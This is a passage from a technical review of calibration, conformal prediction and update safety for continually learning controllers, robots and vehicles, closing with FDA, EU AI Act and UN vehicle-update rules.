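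The second row is a useful control because it also uses an ensemble, but plans with the most optimistic network's score. It does no better overall than a single network, so the way the planner handled disagreement mattered, as well as the extra networks. The gain on unusual turns is uncertain because the standard errors there are 11 to 14 points. The gain on roundabouts is clearer, but the car still failed more than half the time, which is not safe. With average scores, infractions per kilometre were about 96% lower than with one network on hills but higher on unusual turns, although the uncertainty in those figures is large.

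Filos and colleagues also examined 50 crashes for each planner and recorded the uncertainty four seconds before impact. The variance between networks was a useful warning, but the single network's likelihood was not. They then built a system that requests help from an expert whenever the variance passes a threshold and learns from the expert's driving. In the tests, the expert was the simulator's autopilot, and success on the hardest roads rose as it supplied more demonstrations.

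This system, AdaRIP, comes close to the deployment described in continual-learning papers, since it uses uncertainty to choose when to ask for help and updates its model with the answers. But Filos and colleagues describe it as prone to catastrophic forgetting and leave that problem open. Their tests show that it can learn to drive on a new kind of road, but not whether it can still drive on the old ones. They also did not measure whether any of its probabilities were calibrated. They used validation data to set the threshold, allowing a chosen rate of missed warnings.

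### Robot models that follow instructions

Robots increasingly use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured how closely such models' confidence matches their actual rate of success. They tested four models, including OpenVLA and MolmoAct, on simulated tasks such as putting a wine bottle on a rack. Each set of tasks had 500 trials.

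Robot models such as OpenVLA have no distribution over their weights. OpenVLA describes each movement with seven tokens, one for each dimension of the action, and assigns a probability to every possible token. Zollo and Zemel averaged the probabilities of the chosen tokens and treated the result as the chance that the whole task would succeed. This average is only a proxy for the chance of success, because the model may assign a high probability to its next movement even after a mistake that makes the task fail, such as knocking over a bottle.

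In tests of OpenVLA, calibration improved sharply until about halfway through a task, then levelled off or got worse. Averaging the confidence over all steps so far helped separate failures from successes, but generally raised the expected calibration error (ECE). Near the end of a task, almost all the trials with the lowest average confidence failed, even though that average was still high. An engineer could use the average to pick out the trials most likely to fail, but a planner that treated it as a probability of success would greatly overestimate those trials' chances.

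The simplest remedy tested needs no weight posterior. A language model rephrased each instruction in 20 ways, and the robot's confidence was averaged across the rephrasings, while the robot still acted on the original wording. This reduced OpenVLA's expected calibration error (ECE) by up to about 40%, but for MolmoAct, one of the two ECE measures rose slightly. Anyone who proposes a weight posterior for such a robot should compare it with this method.

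Zollo and Zemel also illustrated how a robot might use its confidence to decide when to stop. It would halt if it was close to an object and its confidence was in the lowest tenth for that stage of the task. In one trial, this rule would have stopped the robot before it knocked over a wine bottle. In another, confidence fell below the threshold during a grasp that succeeded. They present these as examples rather than a tested safety system. The study measures calibration carefully, but it doesn't show that calibration prevents accidents.

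Other recent work aims to detect failures directly. Zollo and Zemel describe SAFE, a 2025 detector that uses a robot model's internal representations and is meant to work across tasks. They also describe a 2026 system in which a separate verifier decides whether the robot should act, ask a question or request help. Neither approach depends on a posterior kept for continual learning.

Measuring calibration on physical robots would be expensive because it takes many trials. Even 500 trials leave only about 42 in each of 12 bins, so at a true success rate of 80%, chance alone would shift each bin's observed rate by about 5 percentage points on average. Zollo and Zemel cite this cost as one reason for working in simulation.

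### Controllers that learn in sequence

In *Kalman Bayesian Transformer*, Jing, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested a controller that, unlike any of those above, carries a posterior from one batch of data to the next and then discards the data. The controller was a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and its task was to balance a simulated inverted pendulum, a pole hinged to a moving cart. It had learned from an ideal controller for a light, short pole, and then had to adapt to a pole ten times heavier and ten times longer.

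They froze most of the network and replaced its last linear layer with a small Bayesian network. After each new example, the program works backwards through this network with formulas from Kalman smoothing, a standard way of estimating hidden quantities from noisy measurements. The change in a weight is

Δw = Cov(w, u) / Var(u) × Δu

where u is the output the weight helps to produce and Δu is the correction it needs. Suppose u is the sum of two independent weights with variances of 0.09 and 0.01. To raise u by 1, the first weight moves by 0.9 and the second by 0.1. As in BGD, the more certain weight changes less, but the update uses a formula instead of random draws.

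The baseline retrained the original network for 100 passes on a small memory of recent examples, and emptied the memory when new ones arrived. Across 400 examples and ten trials, the Bayesian controller balanced the new pendulum more often than retraining did with memories of 10, 20, 25 or 50 examples, while holding only one example at a time. Jing and colleagues also tested memories of 75 and 100 examples but do not claim an advantage over those. Each Bayesian update took much less time than retraining.

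The memory comparison is less favourable to the Bayesian method than it sounds. Each stored example is a state of four numbers and a control action, so a hundred of them may well take less space than the means and covariances of the Bayesian weights. An ordinary replay method that kept a sample of all the old data, instead of emptying its memory, would also have been a stronger baseline.

The retrained controller often became less successful as more data arrived, while the Bayesian controller did not. Jing and colleagues attribute the decline to catastrophic forgetting, but all the new examples came from the heavy pendulum, and only success on that pendulum was scored. The experiment therefore shows that the Bayesian controller learned more steadily from a stream of data about one system, but whether it could still balance the light pole is unknown.

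They also tested the uncertainty estimates by adding noise with variances of 0, 10, 20 and 50 to the training data. The predicted variance rose with the noise and matched it better at higher levels. This is related to calibration, but it is weak evidence because the algorithm receives the covariance of the data as an input. A harder test would be whether the controller became less certain when the pendulum changed, before it had learned the new one. They also never used the uncertainty to trigger an action such as stopping the cart.

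Medical studies have a similar gap. Serra and Buettner measured calibration on skin-lesion images that arrived in sequence, but their networks had no weight distribution. Sørensen and colleagues included networks with weight distributions in their comparison on sleep recordings, but those networks did not keep learning. Both studies scored predictions and did not measure harm to patients.

### Calibrated probabilities or a useful ranking

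| Study | Source of uncertainty | Platform | Baseline | Safety measure | Calibration measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | Ensemble and dropout | Simulated and real drone, model car | Same method without uncertainty | Crashes and their speed during training | No |
| Lütjens and colleagues | Ensemble and dropout | Simulated vehicle among pedestrians | Same method without uncertainty | Collisions | No |
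| Michelmore and colleagues | Weight distributions and dropout | Simulated car | Same controller without warnings | Safe drives | No |
| Filos and colleagues | Ensemble | Simulated car | Single-network planner and others | Journeys without infractions | No |
| Zollo and Zemel | Token probabilities | Simulated robot arms | Confidence from the original instruction | Task success, with no tested intervention | Yes |
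| Jing and colleagues | Weight distribution | Simulated pendulum | Retraining on a small memory | Successful balancing | Only variance against known noise |

The studies in which uncertainty made a machine safer did not measure calibration, and their designs suggest that the safety gains did not depend on it. For example, if a software fault squared every confidence value in the car that slows down below 70% agreement, 0.7 would become 0.49. An engineer who watched the same test drives would then set the threshold at 0.49, and the car would slow down at the same moments. The same applies to AdaRIP's threshold for calling an expert and to a rule that stops a robot when its confidence is in the lowest tenth of its values.

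In the collision-avoidance studies, the planner multiplies uncertainty by a weight λ, which the user chooses, and adds the result to the other terms it minimizes. The scale of the uncertainty matters, but the user can correct for it by changing λ. If the drone's networks disagreed only half as much as they should, doubling λ would produce the same flight. The drone needed its networks to disagree more in dangerous situations than in safe ones, and the test with a constant penalty shows that they did.

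A good ranking may therefore be enough for a fixed machine, as long as its engineers have seen enough failures to choose a threshold. It is not enough for the planner McAllister and colleagues imagined, which weighs the chance of a crash against the drawbacks of stopping. A good ranking may also fail when one threshold has to serve several conditions. Suppose that when a delivery robot is 70% confident in an action, the action fails 2% of the time on dry pavement but 30% of the time in snow. Even if the robot's confidence ranked the risks perfectly within each condition, a threshold that was safe on dry pavement would still be dangerous in snow.

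Continual learning can create this problem even if the weather stays the same, because training on a new task can change how often a model's 70% confident predictions are correct on an old one. Experimenters could test the effect on safety directly by setting penalties for stopping and crashing in advance, training a robot on several conditions in turn, and letting it act on its predicted probabilities. They would then repeat the drives with probabilities recalibrated for each condition and compare the number of crashes and unnecessary stops. If those numbers were the same, calibration would matter less to the robot's safety than papers on continual learning suggest.

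## Using uncertainty estimates in a deployed system that keeps learning

A deployed system often has to use its confidence to decide whether to act or hand over to a person. Suppose a wrong action carries a loss of 100 and a handover a loss of 5, in any unit. If the probability of error is p, acting has an expected loss of 100p, so the system should act only when p is below 5%. The table shows what happens when the system's estimate of p is wrong.

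| Stated error | True error | Decision | Expected cost | Cost of the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | Act | 10 | 5 |
| 10% | 2% | Hand over | 5 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 4% | Act | 4 | 5 |
| 40% | 70% | Hand over | 5 | 70 |

In the first row, overconfidence doubles the cost. In the last two, the stated error is badly wrong but the decision is still right, because the stated and actual errors are on the same side of 5%. ECE is therefore only a rough guide to how much harm miscalibration does. A more useful test would collect the cases with a stated error just under 5% and count how many the system gets wrong.

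The threshold also depends on what happens after a handover. Some handovers may end in an accident, for example because the driver was reading. If 3% do, and each accident costs 100, the average handover costs 8 and the threshold rises to 8%.

### The cost of sampling

A moving machine's uncertainty estimate has to be ready in time to act on, and each draw of the weights requires a separate run of the network. If each run takes 10 milliseconds, ten draws done one after another take a tenth of a second, and a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 2 metres in that time. The 738 draws in Michelmore and colleagues' bound would take 7.4 seconds, in which the car would travel 148 metres. A graphics processor can run many draws at once, but this uses more memory and power.

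Fewer draws make the estimate noisier. Suppose the error probabilities from individual draws average 3%, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. An average over ten draws then has a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so it will quite often exceed 5% and cause a needless handover. With 100 draws, the standard deviation is 0.6 points.

Published timings are scarce beyond Cottart and colleagues' 45 milliseconds per image for BiMU, which includes some training. *A Conformal Predictive Measure for Assessing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pitsiorlas, Jamoussi and Kountouris, 2025) describes Bayesian and ensemble methods as computationally intensive and hard to scale in continual learning, but gives no latencies. Running the network once with the mean weights avoids the extra computation but loses the disagreement between draws.

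### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is the main alternative with a guarantee. It works with any model and outputs a set of possible answers. It uses a score that is higher when an answer fits the model's prediction worse, such as −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to that answer. Suppose an engineer computes the score of the correct answer for each of 199 held-out examples. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the 180th smallest score. For a new input, the set contains every answer whose score is at or below this threshold.

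The guarantee assumes that the new example is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that every ordering of the 200 examples is equally likely. Barring ties, the new score is then equally likely to take any of the 200 ranks, so it falls within the first 180 with a probability of 180/200, or 90%. This holds even if the model's probabilities are wrong, although a bad model produces larger sets.

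However, the 90% is an average over possible held-out samples. With 199 examples, coverage varies from system to system with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, and a system with an unlucky sample will have low coverage for as long as it uses that sample. *When Can We Reuse a Calibration Set for Multiple Conformal Predictions?* (Balinsky and Balinsky, 2025) proposes a correction that allows one sample to be reused for many predictions while keeping the intended coverage with high probability.

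Coverage also differs from the error rate in the cost calculation. Suppose a robot acts only when its prediction set contains a single answer. Out of 1,000 inputs, 800 get a single answer, of which 90 are wrong, and 200 get larger sets, of which 10 miss the correct answer. Coverage is 90%, but the robot is wrong in about 11% of the cases where it acts. To enforce the 5% threshold, its engineers would have to measure errors among those cases directly.

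A weight posterior could still help by supplying the conformal score. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) warns that Bayesian predictors depend on "many unverifiable and/or incorrect assumptions" for their coverage, and recommends using the Bayesian predictive density as the score. Calibrating on held-out data then ensures coverage even if the posterior is wrong. If the Bayesian model is right, the prediction sets are also the best available at that coverage, under some technical conditions. The posterior therefore has to rank the possible answers well, but its probabilities don't have to be calibrated.

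None of this holds after a large change in the inputs. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) compares conformal and Bayesian methods on seven datasets. Without a shift, conformal coverage was close to its target on every dataset, and neural Bayesian methods nearly matched it, though they don't guarantee coverage. Coverage fell under a mild shift and collapsed under a severe one, where no method that had to make a prediction for every input reached its target. *Conformal Uncertainty Indicator for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), which studies models that adapt while in use, cites earlier findings that even subtle shifts can sharply reduce coverage.

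### Why an update can invalidate a threshold

Retraining breaks exchangeability even when the world stays the same, because the held-out scores came from the old weights and the new scores come from the new ones. Retraining can also invalidate a cutoff that an engineer chose by watching test drives. Suppose an update doubles all of a classifier's logits. Its answers don't change, but its stated chance of error on an input with logits of 2 and 0 falls from 12% to 1.8%. Under the 5% rule, the system would have handed this input to a person before the update, but it will now act on its own answer, even though that answer is no more likely to be right.

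*Continual Calibration* measured this effect in language models with up to 8 billion parameters, adapted to one task after another. Thresholds set for 90% coverage before the first task stayed fixed throughout. Across seven sequences of classification tasks, average coverage fell by 20.6 points and average accuracy by 5.4 points. The table gives the losses for the largest model on the most varied sequence.

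| Training | Accuracy lost (points) | Coverage lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 8.3 | 33.1 |
| EWC | 4.1 | 28.5 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 4.6 | 29.7 |
| Replay of 5% of old data | 1.7 | 22.8 |

EWC halved the loss of accuracy but prevented only about a seventh of the loss of coverage, so protecting the weights does little to keep a threshold valid.

The paper's most dramatic example is weaker than it looks because it comes from a task the model had not yet trained on. In a smaller model, coverage on a sentence-comparison task fell from 87% to 34% after training on film reviews, while accuracy moved by only two points. But accuracy was 30%, about what guessing among three answers would give, so it had little room to fall. On the film reviews, which the model had learned, coverage stayed between 89% and 91% after four of the next five tasks and dropped to 75% after the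 other.

Refitting a separate threshold for each task on 200 held-out labelled examples cut the 33.1-point loss to 1.8 points. A single threshold fitted to all the tasks together left a loss of 5.6 points because it controls only the average across tasks. With separate thresholds, the loss was 4.8 points using 50 examples per task and 0.6 points using 1,000. Using separate thresholds requires knowing which task each input belongs to and having labelled data from every old task.

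### Checks before an update takes effect

Before a new version of the system controls anything, it should pass tests on held-out examples from every old condition as well as the new one. Engineers would refit temperatures and thresholds separately for each condition, since Serra and Buettner found that the best temperature varies from task to task. The engineers would then use fresh examples to measure how often the system is wrong when it acts.

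Rare hazards need a separate score because failures on them barely change overall accuracy. If 20 of 10,000 test images show black ice, a model that starts failing on all 20 loses only 0.2 points of overall accuracy. A few successes on ice are also weak evidence that the model is reliable there. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, a tester needs 59 independent trials without a failure, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such trials, so testers would have to stage or simulate most of them.

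Frequent updates also create more chances for a bad update to pass testing. If a test wrongly passes 5% of bad updates and the learner produces one bad update a week, two or three will pass each year on average.

Pitsiorlas and colleagues propose using the average size of the conformal sets on old tasks to detect forgetting. They trained small networks on five classes of images and then added the other five one at a time. On four datasets, larger sets correlated with lower accuracy on earlier tasks, and the correlation was stronger with EWC. But this method uses labelled examples from the old tasks, which can also be used to measure accuracy directly, so set size is more useful as a supplement that shows how uncertain the model has become.

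The operator also needs to be able to restore the previous model. The backup should include the temperatures and thresholds that were set for the old weights and, in a Bayesian learner, the old variances. If an engineer restored BGD's earlier means but kept its newer, smaller variances, the model would learn more slowly than it did before the update. Restoring the old model may be unsafe if the conditions that prompted the update persist, so the system should also be able to stop or hand over more often.

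### Correcting the threshold as outcomes arrive

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, removed the need for exchangeability by letting the threshold respond to misses. Let α be the miss rate the user accepts and α_t the rate the method aims for at step t. After each prediction, err_t is 1 if the true outcome fell outside the set and 0 if it fell inside. The update is

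α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

where γ controls the speed of adjustment. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005. Take α = 0.1, start at α₁ = 0.1, and suppose the first set misses:

α₂ = 0.1 + 0.005 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.0955

The method now aims for fewer misses and makes its sets larger. If the second set contains the outcome, then

α₃ = 0.0955 + 0.005 × (0.1 − 0) = 0.0960

Nine hits raise α_t by as much as one miss lowers it, so a 10% miss rate leaves α_t unchanged overall. If a run of misses pushes α_t below zero, the next prediction set includes every possible outcome, so it can't miss and α_t rises again.

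Because α_t can never stray far, the miss rate over T predictions differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

which is 181/T in this example. The bound holds however the data change, and even if the model itself changes at every step, so it suits a continual learner. But it takes time to become useful. After 1,000 predictions it still allows a deviation of 18 points, and it reaches one point only after 18,100. That takes about five hours at one prediction a second, and almost 50 years at one a day.

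In tests on stock-market volatility, the adaptive method kept coverage over two-year periods near 90%. With a fixed threshold, coverage fell far below that for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

The guarantee covers the long-run average miss rate and does not ensure safety at any particular moment. Suppose 5% of a delivery robot's predictions concern snow. If the robot missed on all of them and on 5.3% of the rest, its overall miss rate would still be about 10%. A larger γ would help it react to snow faster, but would also make its prediction sets fluctuate more in ordinary weather.

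Enforcing the average too strictly can make a method adjust its prediction sets unnecessarily. Over a million predictions, a perfectly calibrated method with a 10% miss rate would average 100,000 misses, with a standard deviation of 300 from chance alone. The bound above allows a deviation of only 181, so the adaptive method has to keep widening or narrowing its sets to offset chance variation, even when nothing has changed. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) proves that if the permitted deviation in the number of misses grows at least as fast as √T, a method can obey the limit on any data and still match ordinary conformal prediction, up to a constant factor, when the data are stable. Any tighter limit makes coverage at individual moments worse. The paper's method uses an ordinary conformal set and overrides it only when the limit requires.

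### When the true outcome is missing

The update also requires the true outcome, which is often never available in deployment. If a car brakes because it predicts a collision, its data won't show whether it would have crashed without braking.

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, handle outcomes that arrive only some of the time. Their method tracks the score threshold q directly:

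q_(t+1) = q_t + (γ / p_t)(err_t − α) × obs_t

The term obs_t is 1 if the outcome is known and 0 otherwise, and p_t is the probability of learning it. If the system sees one outcome in ten, each counts ten times as much. The long-run guarantee still holds, but the update steps are larger. In predictions of Amazon's share price with outcomes revealed a tenth of the time, a high learning rate led to very wide intervals, while lower rates kept coverage near the target with narrower intervals.

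Zhao and colleagues used this to decide when a robot arm should ask for help. After the arm had learned to wipe away a line with a straight stroke, its human teacher switched to a zigzag. The arm's intervals widened, and it asked for more corrections than a robot that relied on ensemble disagreement and learned the new motion faster. The teacher's action supplied the true outcome, which is harder to obtain in collision avoidance. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is asymptotic, while robot deployments are finite.

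### Bayesian versions

*Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) combines conformal and Bayesian methods for data that change. It puts a prior on the distribution of the held-out data and reweights it towards the inputs the system now receives, using the same ratio of new to old frequencies as Park and colleagues. This gives a posterior over the risk of every possible threshold, which is more useful for calculating expected loss than one fixed set. Because the ratio is estimated, Lou and Luo also prove limits on the harm that errors in it can do. Their posterior describes the held-out data, so it does not depend on a distribution over the network's weights.

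*Conformal Bayes under Label Shift* (2026) compares correcting the conformal threshold with shifting the posterior over the model's parameters when the frequency of each outcome changes. In synthetic tests, shifting the posterior gave narrower intervals at the same target coverage in one setting, while correcting the threshold worked better in another. The comparison covers only a single change, so it doesn't show how either approach would perform over a sequence of tasks.

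*The Benefit of Being Bayesian in Online Conformal Prediction* (2024) replaces the adaptive update with a Bayesian method that can handle several confidence levels at once. It also argues against judging such methods by their long-run coverage frequency, which Gibbs and Candès's theorem controls.

### Rules for models that change after approval

Regulators face a version of the stale-threshold problem, because an approval rests on tests of a model that may later change. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers seek advance approval for future changes through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. The current version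 of this guidance dates from 18 August 2025 (Yoo, 2025, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*). Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) describes this as particularly useful for devices designed to evolve.

The FDA's summary of the guidance does not mention calibrated uncertainty. A manufacturer whose device refers doubtful scans to a doctor could still include calibration in its validation method, with a limit for each patient group.

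The European Union's AI Act addresses continued learning more directly. As adopted in 2024, Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems that learn in use to be designed to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a model that learns only from the patients it sent for a scan gets no evidence about those it wrongly sent home. Under Article 43(4), changes that the provider defined at the initial assessment do not count as a "substantial modification", which is close to the American approach.

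Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a substantial modification as an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A hospital that made such a change by retraining a purchased system on its own patients' data would take on the legal duties of a provider. A provider with reason to think its system no longer complies must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, so being able to restore an earlier version has legal as well as practical value.

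These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, a regulation amending the Act, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products under EU safety law. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but does not specifically require calibrated uncertainty.

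Aircraft and road vehicles come under separate laws, and Article 2(2) applies only a few of the EU AI Act's provisions to them. The rule on feedback loops therefore doesn't bind the maker of a self-driving car directly. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that Articles 102 to 109 instead require the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account in those sectors.

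For road vehicles, UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to manage software updates and to assess whether an update affects an approved system. If a wireless update fails, the vehicle must be able to restore the earlier version or enter a safe state. An update that installs correctly but leaves the model overconfident would not trigger this safeguard. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that finish learning before approval, but not those that learn in operation. A manufacturer could still use continual learning between versions, as long as it froze and tested each version before flight.
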